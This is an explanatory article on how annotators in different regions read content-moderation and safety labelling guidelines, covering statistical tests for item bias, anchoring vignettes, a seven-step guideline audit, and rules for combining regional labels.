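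Adding a similar term for each group the comments targeted showed that every model was more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than its overall severity predicted. Most were less likely than predicted to rate comments about gay people as hateful. A company could replace "model" with "region" and "target group" with "topic" to test whether annotators in one country are unusually strict about, say, alcohol.

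The reanalysis also found high agreement among the models (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758) on a question whose rating scale did not work. The question was about violence and had five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On a working scale, each step up should require a more violent comment than the last. The models' thresholds for these steps were out of order, so at least one middle answer was never the most likely choice for any comment. A team that checked only agreement would have kept all five answers and treated the distances between them as meaningful.

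This problem also occurs with people, and the scale for them had already merged the five answers to this question into two. The usual remedy is to merge answers until the thresholds are in order. A company that does this for bridge items should check each region separately, since a scale may work in one and fail in another.

### Finding the items that still differ

When one group of pupils does worse on a question, test designers have long had to decide whether the question is unfair to that group or the group is weaker at the subject. They compare pupils from different groups who have similar total scores. If the groups still perform differently on the question, it shows differential item functioning. Wallin and Huang (2026) stress in *Differential Item Functioning* that this is a reason to examine the question's content, not proof that the question is unfair.

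For annotation, the annotators take the place of the pupils and the bridge items take the place of the questions. An annotator's overall score is the number of other bridge items they marked as inappropriate. Leaving out the item under test stops it from influencing the score used to judge it. The company then fits a logistic regression for each item:

> log-odds of "inappropriate" = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × region + b₃ × (score × region)

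Suppose there are 20 other bridge items and annotators mark 10 of them on average. The score is the number marked minus 10, and "region" is 0 at home and 1 abroad. The coefficients then mean the following:

- b₀ is the log-odds that a home annotator of average strictness marks the item.
- b₁ shows how much more likely home annotators are to mark it for each other item they marked.
- b₂ is the difference between the regions among annotators with an average score. If b₃ is zero, the same difference in log-odds applies at every score, which statisticians call uniform differential item functioning.
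- b₃ shows whether the regional difference grows or shrinks as the score rises. If it isn't zero, the differential item functioning is non-uniform.

The table gives invented results for the message asking a colleague what she earns, with b₀ = −1, b₁ = 0.2 and b₂ = 1.5.

| Other items marked | Home | Abroad, if b₃ = 0 | Abroad, if b₃ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 38% | 62% |
| 10 | 27% | 62% | 62% |
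| 15 | 50% | 82% | 62% |

In the third column, annotators abroad are more likely to mark the message than equally strict annotators at home, but stricter annotators still mark it more often. In the last column, general strictness doesn't affect the label abroad. Annotators there may be answering a different question, such as whether employment contracts allow people to discuss their pay.

The company should correct for the number of items it tests, and consider the size of each difference as well as its statistical significance. McNemar's test does not adjust for how strict annotators are in general.

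### Two explanations for the same labels

The regression works only if annotators in both regions read the other bridge items the same way. If they read several of them differently, the overall score no longer measures general strictness, and the error affects every comparison.

Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five questions. In the table, bridge items replace their questions. Each figure is the logit for region B minus the logit for region A, so a positive number means that B is more likely to mark the item.

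| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| General strictness of B | 0 | +0.8 |
| Calling a report "rubbish" | 0 | −0.8 |
| Swearing at a colleague | 0 | −0.8 |
| Mocking an accent | 0 | −0.8 |
| Joking about religion | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Asking about pay | +0.8 | 0 |

In the first explanation, the regions are equally strict overall, but region B objects more to two topics. In the second, region B is much stricter overall but unusually lenient about insults. For each item, the overall difference plus the item's own difference gives the same total in both columns, so both explanations predict exactly the same labels. A company that assumed the question about pay meant the same thing everywhere would arrive at the second explanation, and adding annotators would not reveal the mistake.

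The gap between "rubbish" and the question about pay is 0.8 logits in both columns, so the labels show that the regions treat the two items differently relative to each other. The labels can't show which item is unusual.

Statisticians often prefer the explanation with the fewest or smallest differences between items. Here that means using the median difference, zero, as the baseline, which leads to the first explanation. But this assumes that most of the items are sound. If three of the five had been about religion or pay, the same rule could have given the wrong baseline. Another common procedure removes suspicious items, recalculates the scores and repeats until the list stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable list doesn't prove the remaining items are sound, because the first scores, which may have been contaminated, helped decide which items stayed.

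A company comparing a dozen countries may not find any item that works identically in all of them. Some methods therefore allow every item to vary slightly between groups. These methods still rely on an assumption about how the differences are distributed, which the company cannot confirm from the labels.

In the extreme case, annotators in region B misread the criterion in a way that makes every item seem one logit worse. This looks exactly like a threshold shift, so an absence of unusual items doesn't prove that the regions interpret the criterion the same way.

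### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers face the same problem when people rate their own lives. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed asking people to also rate a few imaginary characters from short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. These additional ratings show how each person uses the scale.

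The researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexicans reported having less say than the Chinese, although Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out of office in a free election. The same people then rated five characters who lacked clean drinking water. One character, Alison, supported an opposition candidate who was likely to win, and another, Moses, couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

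When the researchers replaced each person's answer with its position relative to the characters, the result reversed. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below that of the character Moses.

The method makes two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the characters. Vignette equivalence means everybody understands each character's situation the same way, apart from random error.

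A company could use vignettes to compare ratings of messages. Suppose an annotator in region A rates a mildly rude vignette 2, a very rude one 4 and a real message 3, while an annotator in region B rates them 1, 3 and 2. Their ratings of the message differ, but both place it between the two vignettes. Response consistency may be easier to achieve here than in a survey about people's own lives, because annotators always judge other people's messages. Vignette equivalence, though, is the same assumption that bridge items require.

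That assumption failed when Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, tested widely used health vignettes in ten countries. In the weaker test, between 44% and 70% of people, depending on the topic, put five characters in the expected order of health. Some of the errors may have been carelessness, but the stronger test, which compared how far apart different groups placed the characters, rejected equivalence for all eight topics. With about 12,000 people per topic, even small differences would be statistically significant, but the differences between countries were large, and usually larger than those between men and women or between levels of education.

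The researchers suggest this could happen if people in a rich country see a character's yearly visit to the doctor as a sensible check-up, while people in a poor country see it as a sign of illness. Even the stronger test has to assume that everybody sees one of the characters the same way. Neither test would detect a difference if people in one country saw all five characters as healthier, by the same amount, than people in other countries did.

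### Evidence that bridge items mean the same

Choosing bridge items on expert advice doesn't solve the problem by itself because, as King and colleagues note, it begs the question of how the experts know. Davani and colleagues used their own judgement to choose the five control comments in *D3CODE*. One mentioned a newspaper rebuttal by Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, which may not be a neutral subject everywhere. The study excluded anyone who objected to the control comments, so the remaining data could not be used to test whether the comments meant the same in all 21 countries.

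Better evidence has to come from outside the labels. The company can ask several people in each region to explain a bridge item in their own words and say what, if anything, they think is wrong with it. It should drop items that people explain differently, but keep those they understand alike and judge differently. Concrete details help because "he drank six beers at lunch" is less open to interpretation than "he drank heavily", though people may still disagree about how bad it is. Researchers can check people's ratings of their eyesight against an eye test, but there is no equivalent test for offensiveness.

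Translated bridge items need particular care. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 small language models on the same questions in several languages. After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, an average of 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the general knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. These rates depend on the assumption that the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages were equivalent across them. The rates don't apply to annotators, because the test-takers were models and the questions had correct answers, but they suggest that translation can change individual items even when the set as a whole seems comparable.

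Finally, the company can repeat the analysis with different halves of the bridge set. If region B seems 0.7 logits stricter with one half and 0.8 with the other, the estimate is reasonably stable. If the figures are 0.1 and 1.2, the company should report both rather than choose one. Even a stable estimate could be wrong if all the bridge items share the same error.

### One question, or groups nobody recorded

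Some projects have no bridge items, only one rating question that each region answered about its own users' messages. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, proposes a method for surveys in a similar position. It compares the average and spread of each country's answers, and shrinks the differences so that only the more robust ones stand out. Indonesia stood out on a question about happiness, but Padgett acknowledges that Indonesians may be happier or may tend to give higher answers. A company using this method likewise couldn't tell whether one country's messages were ruder or its annotators stricter, so a few bridge items would be more useful.

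In other projects, annotators may differ more by job, age or language than by country. Those who have worked in offices may interpret "unsuitable for a workplace" differently from those who have worked on farms. If the company recorded these traits, it can search for combinations that divide annotators by how they label. If it didn't, it can use a mixture model to infer groups from the labels alone, by estimating each annotator's probability of belonging to each group. It can then check whether one group is more common in some regions.

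A mixture model may find two groups even when everyone reads the rule alike, because it may treat a few annotators who are much stricter than the rest as a separate group. Wallin and Huang therefore suggest comparing the mixture model with a simpler one in which the groups differ only in their general level of strictness. Even if the simpler model fits worse, the company would have to interview members of each group to learn what distinguishes them.

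### Which tests researchers have applied to regions

Of the methods here, multilevel models are the main one that researchers have already applied to annotators' regions, in *D3CODE* and in the later analysis of eight safety datasets. Kennedy's team applied the Rasch model to annotators in one country, and Sachdeva and Boudol applied it to language models. Differential item functioning and mixture models come from exams and questionnaires, and anchoring vignettes come from surveys of health and politics. None of the studies described here used these other methods to compare how annotators in different regions label particular items.

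Researchers could start with four existing safety datasets, identified by Saakyan and colleagues, in which people in different countries rated the same items. These shared items could serve as bridge items. Two of the datasets, *D3CODE* and the CREHate dataset by Lee and colleagues, have only a few annotators per item in each region or country, so they are better suited to testing topics. The other two have more. On average, 52 people in the United States and India rated each chatbot conversation in DICES-990, and the survey of Facebook users has about 100 ratings per country for each type of harm. These two could show whether raters in different countries differ mainly in strictness or also in how they read particular items, if enough of the shared items mean the same in each country.

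## Auditing a guideline before and during use

An audit of the guideline itself can start before anyone has labelled anything, whereas bridge items and regional comparisons need labels, which cost money and arrive late. The rewritten, prescriptive workplace rule is a good test case because its author probably considers it finished. Under this rule, annotators mark a message or photograph as inappropriate if it (1) shows someone drinking alcohol during their working hours, (2) swears at the person who receives it, unless the people involved are clearly joking, or (3) insults people because of their race, religion, caste or another listed characteristic.

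The table lists the seven steps of an audit. The costs are rough estimates for a guideline of a few pages used in two regions. The first five steps come before launch, and the last two continue as long as people use the guideline.

| Step | Output | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record who wrote the guideline, where, in which language and under which law | A one-page record | An hour or two | Beliefs the authors don't know they hold |
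| 2. Mark every word that leaves the standard to the reader | A list of clauses to test | Half a day, plus a small test on cases | Clear-sounding words that people apply differently |
| 3. Swap each example for a local counterpart | Cases that the rule fails to decide or decides absurdly | A day per region | Situations that nobody thought of |
| 4. Translate, back-translate, and have annotators explain clauses | A corrected translation and a list of misreadings | Translation fees and about ten half-hour interviews per language | Clauses that people explain alike but apply differently |
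| 5. Compare two wordings in two regions | An estimate of how much of the gap is due to wording | 1,600 labels or more | Whether the new wording is better |
| 6. Check who set the gold items and who fails them | Failure rates for each gold item and region | A day or two, if the records exist | Gold answers that annotators have learned to give |
| 7. Read annotators' reasons and complaints | Reasons that no label covers | A few hours a month | The views of people who stay silent |

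### Step 1: recording where the guideline came from

For the workplace rule, the record would show that one policy writer drafted it in English at head office, that rule 1 comes from that office's staff handbook, and that most of the list in rule 3 comes from the home country's discrimination law. A reviewer abroad can then ask which groups that law leaves out.

Two documentation schemes cover parts of this record. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describe the language varieties in a dataset and the backgrounds of its annotators and of the people who developed the guideline. CrowdWorkSheets, which Mark Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, lists questions about crowdsourced labelling, including how the team chose the wording of its instructions and checked that they were clear. Cui and colleagues consider data statements and a similar scheme, datasheets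 for datasets, an important step towards well-documented data.

Many projects have not even published their instructions. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined 74 machine learning papers in social computing. About 43% reported giving annotators definitions or examples, 9% gave them only the question, and 47% contained too little information to tell. According to *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), 76% of recent competitions at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, did not report their labelling instructions.

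These counts are several years old and measure whether projects report instructions, not whether they complete a data statement or answer the CrowdWorkSheets questions. But they suggest that an outsider who wants to audit a published dataset often has no guideline to read.

### Step 2: finding the words that leave the standard to the reader

In the rewritten rule, an auditor would mark "swears", "clearly joking" and "insults". Words like "overall" are harder to spot. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), students labelled the attitudes expressed in sentences such as "You just tend to remember the occasional miss, you do." The guideline told them to focus on the overall evaluative meaning. This left students to decide whether to label what a sentence stated or what it implied, and agreement was low.

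A more reliable test is to see whether people disagree when they apply a clause to particular cases. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 versions of a university speech policy, ranging from vague to precise, and paraphrased 20 real campus disputes. For each policy, 30 American adults judged whether it permitted the speech in each dispute, and separately whether it prohibited it. Somebody who answered "no" to both questions counted as half a vote for "permitted". The disagreement about one dispute is:

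> Disagreement = 4 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the average vote for "permitted". The result is 0 if everybody agrees and 1 if they split evenly or if nobody can tell what the policy means. A policy's ambiguity score is the average of these results over all the disputes.

The researchers then tried cheaper methods. When a language model played 30 invented stakeholders, its scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48 with people's scores. Scoring policies with a dictionary of word concreteness was almost no help, and asking a model directly to rate a policy's ambiguity worked only slightly better. In a second test, the researchers wrote policies whose wording gave a misleading impression of how much they would divide readers. The model's direct ratings put these policies in nearly the reverse of the intended order. Because that test was designed to expose this weakness, it shows that direct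 ratings can fail badly but doesn't measure how often they do.

A careful human reader may do better than a dictionary, but testing every marked clause and a few unmarked ones on cases would still be sensible. Dong and colleagues paid each participant $6 to judge 20 disputes under two policies. At that rate, testing two versions of a clause with 30 people would cost $180 plus platform fees.

The same formula can separate general vagueness from a regional difference when there are panels in two regions. Suppose 90% of annotators in region A and 40% in region B think that a rule permits a message. Disagreement is 0.36 in region A, 0.96 in region B, and 0.91 when the company pools two panels of equal size. The pooled figure is 0.25 higher than the regional average of 0.66, and this difference is the square of the 50-point gap between the regions (0.5²). A clause with high disagreement inside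 every region is vague everywhere. If most of the disagreement is between the regions, the clause is more likely to contain a local assumption.

Testing hundreds of clauses on people would be expensive, so several teams have used panels of language models to choose which clauses to examine. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models judge chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations.

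*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. One flagged 48% and the other two about 36% each. The researchers attributed most disagreements to the models interpreting the principles differently rather than to oversights. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also treats disagreement between models as a sign that the text or the rule is ambiguous.

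Such disagreements can also show experts where to spend their time. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions using an early draft of a guideline. Experts labelled cases on which the models disagreed and explained their reasoning, and a model used their explanations to revise the draft. With the revised version, models matched the expert team's labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a version that experts had revised themselves over six months. When experts instead answered general questions about the rules, the best result was 60.5%. People seem to express a rule better by deciding hard cases than by discussing it in the abstract.

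This experiment measured how well models reproduce one expert team's judgement, so it can't show whether that judgement is local. Model panels have a similar limitation. If all the models treat beer at lunch as unprofessional, they will agree about the photograph, and rule 1 will look clear.

Models can also make a rule more consistent by changing what it requires. He, Nadeem and colleagues' method replaced an instruction to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty with one not to "promote or condone" them. The researchers had a single model apply each wording in 12 different ways, such as narrowly or broadly, and its verdicts nearly always matched under the new wording. But a neutral encyclopaedia entry about torture arguably breaks the first version and satisfies the second. Most of the people who checked this change saw no substantial shift in meaning, which suggests that reviewers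 should try both versions on the same cases rather than rely on a general impression of similarity.

### Step 3: swapping the examples

For each example in the guideline, and each case its author had in mind, someone in the other region supplies the nearest local equivalent. The auditor then checks whether the written rule still produces a sensible label. The workplace rule runs into trouble quickly:

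- The author was thinking of office workers with beer. A local reviewer suggests a priest drinking communion wine at Mass. The priest is at work, so rule 1 marks the photograph as inappropriate, which nobody at head office wanted.
- The author was thinking of English swear words. A reviewer in Tokyo suggests *temee*, a very rude word for "you". It may be as hostile as an English swear word, but rule 2 doesn't settle whether using it counts as swearing.
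- For an insult about caste, another reviewer suggests mocking somebody's rural accent. Some annotators would treat this as an insult about social class and others would find no rule against it.

The first case needs an exception and the other two need a decision. In all three, the author's own examples had concealed the problem.

Language models can suggest more cases. Dong and colleagues asked a model for situations that would comply with one policy and break another, which is a good way to find where two wordings diverge. Local reviewers should still check the results, since a model may invent a custom or rely on a stereotype.

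### Step 4: translating and explaining the clauses

In back-translation, a second translator who has not seen the original translates the text back into the first language. This catches omissions and plain mistakes, but it can miss the problem with "offensive" in German, because both *beleidigend* (insulting) and *anstößig* (indecent) can come back as "offensive". Translation can also change the tone. COSI 230B's *Multilingual & Cultural Annotation* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, lists a shift from colloquial to formal language among the usual features of translated text. An instruction about "swearing" could become one about "improper language", which covers more.

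The auditor should ask several annotators to explain each important clause in their own words, and to invent one message that breaks the rule and one that barely complies. Survey researchers use similar interviews to test questionnaires. The invented messages matter most, because annotators can paraphrase "clearly joking" well and still imagine very different jokes.

Ferawati, She and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronizing Approach in Designing Annotation Guidelines for Multilingual Datasets*, revised a guideline in two languages at once to compare attitudes to COVID-19 masks in the United States and Japan. They drafted the guideline in English, translated it into Japanese, and replaced examples with better-fitting ones from Japanese tweets where necessary. Two annotators per language then labelled 1,100 tweets in stages. After each stage, the researchers met the annotators for about an hour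 to discuss disagreements, and applied every change in one language's guideline to the other. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the two annotators for each language.

| Question | Language | First 110 tweets, round 1 | Same 110 tweets, round 3 | All 1,100 tweets, round 3 | All 1,100, after a final discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet about COVID-19 masks? | English | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
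| | Japanese | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Is the writer against masks? | English | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| | Japanese | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Is the writer wearing a mask? | English | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| | Japanese | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The revisions seem to have helped most with the factual question of whether a tweet was about COVID-19 masks. Agreement about the writer's stance hardly changed, even though the researchers had merged "supports masks" and "unclear" into a single category, "not against". Annotators struggled with sarcasm in both languages. The researchers also suggest that people in the two cultures may understand "stance" differently. The last question was particularly difficult in Japanese, because writers often omit the subject of a sentence and annotators couldn't tell who was wearing the mask.

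The gains may not come from the guideline's text. The same four people relabelled the same tweets after meeting to discuss their disagreements, so they may have learned something in those meetings that is still missing from the guideline. Giving only the final version to two new annotators would have been a better test.

The study also measured agreement only within each language, so it can't show whether the English and Japanese pairs drew the line between "against" and "not against" in the same place. All four annotators were graduate students at the researchers' university in Japan, so even comparing the pairs might have revealed little about Americans.

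### Step 5: comparing two wordings in two regions

Suppose a company's safety guideline tells annotators to mark "harmful advice" as unsafe, and its author proposes "advice that could injure someone who follows it" instead. In each region, the company randomly assigns new annotators to one of the two wordings and has everyone label answers from the same set. These are the shares marked unsafe:

| | Region A | Region B | Gap |
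|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| New wording | 30% | 33% | 3 points |

The new wording removes 12 points of the 15-point gap, so on these figures the old wording caused most of it. The remaining 3 points could reflect different values, a misreading that the new wording didn't fix, or chance.

With 400 independent labels in each of the four cells, the standard error of the 12-point change is:

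> √[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 400] = 0.047, or 4.7 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 3 to 21 points. The wording probably matters, but the company can't be sure that it explains most of the gap. The interval for the remaining gap runs from about −3 to 9 points, so the gap may have disappeared or may still be fairly large.

Several labels from one person are not independent, however. If each annotator labels *m* answers, and a share ρ of the variation in labels comes from differences between annotators, the variance grows by this factor:

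> 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each annotator gives 20 answers and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9 and the standard error rises to 8 points. The interval would then include zero, and the company would need about 1,160 labels per cell, from 58 people, to bring the standard error back to 4.7 points. In the *D3CODE* ratings, individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation, which would make the factor 8.5. It is therefore better to hire more annotators and ask each for fewer answers. At 50 cents a label, the rate in Ghafouri and colleagues' example budget, 1,600 labels cost $800 and 4,640 cost $2,320.

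The gap can shrink without the new wording being better. An instruction to mark everything as safe would close it. A wording that makes "unsafe" labels rare will also shrink the gap in percentage points, even if the regions still differ just as much in strictness. If region A's rate fell from 30% to 5%, the same difference in strictness would put region B at about 9%, only 4 points higher. Region A's rate stayed at 30%, which rules out that explanation here. The company should still check that region A marked the same answers as unsafe under both wordings, since its rate could stay the same if changes to individual labels cancelled out.

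The screen layout also needs to be the same everywhere. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American annotators to five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets, with the same definitions in each. One layout put the questions about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen, and the others separated them in different ways. Across layouts, the share of "offensive" labels ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%, and "hate speech" labels from 26.8% to 33.5%. If vendors in regions A and B used different layouts, that alone might produce a gap of several percentage points.

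Language models are a poor substitute for human annotators in this step. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same tweets to seven models in 12 task designs. Asking about both kinds of language together lowered people's rate of "offensive" labels by about 6 points but raised the models' rate by nearly 3.

If models will do the final labelling, the company has to test them separately. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs. They warn that using the same design for every group allows fair comparisons only if it affects all the groups equally. They did not vary the wording, and Kern's annotators were all in one country, so neither study shows how wording and region interact.

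### Step 6: checking the gold items

A guideline may tell annotators to use local standards while its gold items are graded by head office's standards. The auditor should therefore record who chose each gold label and which sentence of the guideline supports it, and treat any label without a supporting sentence as suspect.

Next, the auditor should compare regional failure rates for each item on the entry test. Suppose the test has 20 gold items and a pass mark of 90%. If three of the items depend on head-office customs, an applicant abroad who follows local custom on those three and gets everything else right scores 85% and fails. The company can discover this only if it keeps rejected applicants' answers. Poor language skills can also raise failure rates abroad, so the auditor should check whether the same applicants fail items that any careful reader would pass, such as counting the people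 in a photograph.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes a further check. After a team has settled the reference labels, two people with relevant expertise who had no part in that work label a small sample under the same instructions. The paper uses this to estimate how many of a language model's errors come from ambiguity in the task, but the method can also be used to check gold items. If two careful people in each region keep missing the same gold label, the guideline probably doesn't contain the information they need. The gold label may also be wrong, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises checking for this before blaming a model for poor agreement.

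Training can hide such gaps by teaching annotators the missing rule. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that the need for training shows that the guideline is deficient, and that its writers should add the missing knowledge. That standard may be too strict for human annotators, who also need practice. But if most annotators get an item wrong until a supervisor corrects them, the auditor should ask what the supervisor told them and why the guideline doesn't include it.

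### Step 7: reading reasons and complaints

A free-text box can reveal problems that a fixed set of labels would miss. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 annotators with a mix of ethnicities, genders and ages to judge 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. They rated how harmful each image was, selected reasons such as violence, sexual content or stereotyping, and left 5,372 optional comments.

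Many of these comments gave reasons that the labels didn't cover. Annotators found distorted faces disturbing, although the instructions did not mention image quality. Some judged the prompt as well as the image, despite being told to focus on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes." An image of a man covered in red paint worried people who thought others would see blood. A company that read only the labels could mistake these reasons for disagreements about violence or stereotypes.

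The researchers also asked annotators separately how harmful they found an image themselves and how harmful others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black annotators averaged 1.09 for themselves and 1.23 for others, while white annotators averaged 0.70 and 1.04. The gap was 0.39 points on the first question and 0.19 on the second. If a guideline includes only the question "Is this harmful?", annotators have to choose which of the two to answer, and their choice could double or halve the apparent difference between groups. The researchers recommend asking both questions. They also suggest rating image quality separately and including examples of how people from different cultures might interpret an image.

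Comments represent some annotators much more than others. A third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each and together produced more than a third of the total. An auditor should count the people who mention a problem rather than the comments about it. The researchers couldn't ask annotators follow-up questions, but a company can if it keeps a way to contact them and does not penalise those who complain.

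### What researchers have tested

Step 2 has the most direct evidence, but the studies of people's disagreements and of model panels mostly used English rules and did not compare regions. Step 5 has good experiments within single countries. In the main test across regions, Davani and colleagues' one-sentence definition of "extremely offensive" only slightly reduced regional differences. Ferawati and colleagues tried part of step 4 without a comparison group. Wang and colleagues showed that comments contain information missing from the labels, but they did not test whether revising the guideline in response produces better labels.

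For regional differences, steps 1, 3 and 6 are still mostly proposals. They take few resources and are based on known problems, such as protected groups missing from a list, but there is little evidence of how many problems they find. A company could measure this by planting ten local assumptions in a copy of its guideline and counting how many the auditors catch. The result would probably overestimate how well the steps work, because planted assumptions are ones that somebody has already noticed.

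### Who should do the audit

*Discipline and Label* (2024) argues that the organisation requesting the data may have more control over task design than over any other influence on how annotators categorise people. That organisation should therefore pay for the audit and act on the findings. A vendor can collect complaints, but it usually can't change the guideline, and it may not want to tell a client that the client's rules are confusing.

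Step 1 needs the guideline's author, who can explain what each clause was meant to do but is the person least likely to notice an assumption that feels like common sense. Steps 3 and 4 need several people in each region, with different ages and jobs. A bilingual colleague at head office may not be a good substitute, because somebody who left Jakarta 15 years ago could know the language better than the current customs. The company should pay these reviewers for their time whether or not they find anything, and keep their answers from whoever scores the annotators' work.

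An analyst who didn't write the guideline should run steps 5 and 6 and choose the comparisons before seeing the labels. For step 7, annotators need a contact who has no say over their pay or their access to work. Outside auditors can make the audit more independent, particularly if the company sells the labels or makes public claims based on them. These auditors need the guideline, the gold labels and the records of failed tests, and annotators must be free to talk to them despite any non-disclosure agreement.

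## Revising the guideline and combining the regions' labels

Once an audit has found the clauses that regions apply differently, somebody has to rewrite them. The table lists five ways to do this and the result each would give for the photograph of four people drinking beer at lunch. The results assume that most workplaces in the messaging company's home country forbid drinking and most of those abroad allow it.

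| Remedy | Label for the beer photograph | Fits best when |
|---|---|---|
| One explicit rule everywhere | Inappropriate in both countries | The harm doesn't depend on local custom |
| A common rule that refers to local law or norms | Inappropriate at home only | Countries share a principle but differ on the facts |
| Separate labels for safety and appropriateness | Safe in both countries, with a second label for manners | Danger and rudeness need different responses |
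| Regional guidelines written by local teams | Whatever each team decides | Regions need different categories, and few people will compare the labels |
| A descriptive guideline that keeps the spread of answers | Perhaps 80% object at home and 20% abroad | The company wants to know what people think, or can decide later |

Which of these options can work depends on why the annotators disagreed. An explicit rule can correct a misreading, but if the annotators abroad understood the original rule and objected to it, making it explicit will still leave the app hiding photographs that its users there consider ordinary.

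### Choosing among the five

A single explicit rule for all countries is the easiest to teach, test and criticise. Every gold item can be justified by a sentence in the guideline, and the labels are comparable across countries. Such a rule works well for dangers, such as advice to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, but badly for manners, because whoever writes it imposes one country's manners on the rest.

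A guideline can use the same rule in every region but let the answer vary, as Google's search guideline does when it refers annotators to their locale's cultural standards. But "follow local norms" is nearly as vague as "unsuitable for a workplace" unless the guideline names a source for those norms, such as a particular law, a published list or a panel of local people.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans slurs everywhere but keeps a separate list of them for each market, meaning a combination of country and language. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), a ruling by the body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, describes how the company took one word off its "Arabic" list but left it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. The Board could not tell from Meta's explanations whether the company removed posts containing a listed word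 only in that market or worldwide. The messaging company would face the same question about a message sent from Morocco to Egypt, so its guideline should specify whether to go by the sender's country or the recipient's.

Separate labels for safety and appropriateness let a company remove dangerous content but only put a warning on rude content. They also make test results easier to interpret. When Parrish and colleagues tested a chatbot on the Pakistani English prompts in Pluralis, their automated judge gave it 0 for safety violations and 0.41 for cultural ones, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. A single combined score would have hidden that all of the chatbot's failures were cultural. But annotators have to make two judgements per item, and regions may still disagree about either one.

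Local teams can write rules about things that head office doesn't know about, but the more freedom they have, the harder it is to compare their labels. In Pluralis, for example, the Korean team added polite and casual versions of its prompts, as well as rewrites set in realistic Korean situations. Singapore had 1,000 distinct prompts and Pakistan had 200. Locales also used different procedures to turn annotators' answers into a final label, and Parrish and colleagues advise care in comparing locales. A company that lets local teams write their own rules should still have every region label some bridge items under a common rule.

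A descriptive guideline lets a team postpone choosing a standard. The dataset might record that 16 of 20 annotators at home and 4 of 20 abroad objected to a photograph, and a manager would decide later what the app should do. If the manager changes the policy after a year, nobody has to relabel the photographs. But this remedy needs many annotators per item, and the manager must still eventually decide whether the app shows or hides the photograph.

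The remedies also work together. For a messaging app or a chatbot, the best guideline probably has one explicit rule for physical danger, a named law for each country where legality matters, and a descriptive question about manners.

### Thirty annotators, one answer

A company may still need one label for an item that regions judge differently, whichever guideline it uses. Suppose 30 annotators judge a chatbot's answer. Two of the 20 in region A call it unsafe, as do all 5 in region B and 1 of the 5 in region C. The table shows the results of five rules for combining their labels.

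| Rule | Result | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all annotators | 8 of 30, or 27%: safe | People in B, who see an answer that every local annotator called unsafe |
| Average of the regional rates, with a cut-off of 50% | (10% + 100% + 20%) / 3 = 43%: safe | People in B again |
| Majority of regions | One of three: safe | People in B again |
| Any region's majority is enough | Unsafe everywhere | People in A and C, who lose an answer that 90% and 80% of their annotators accepted |
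| Each region's majority decides for that region | Unsafe in B only | People who disagree with the majority where they live |

The first rule gives region A two thirds of the influence, perhaps only because annotators there were easier to recruit. The second gives each region a third, regardless of its population. The company could instead weight regions by their share of users. If 20% of users live in A, 70% in B and 10% in C, the weighted rate is 74%, and the answer is now labeled unsafe.

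The cut-off matters as much as the weights. A company that wants to do the least total harm should hide an answer when:

> share who find it unsafe × harm of showing it > share who find it safe × harm of hiding it

If the two harms are equal, the cut-off is 50%. If wrongly showing an answer is three times as bad as wrongly hiding one, the cut-off falls to 25%, and the same labels, with a pooled rate of 27%, are enough to hide the answer. More data would make the three regional rates more precise, but it can't determine how much weight each region deserves or how bad each mistake is. Somebody has to make those choices, and a company that takes the majority label makes them without saying so.

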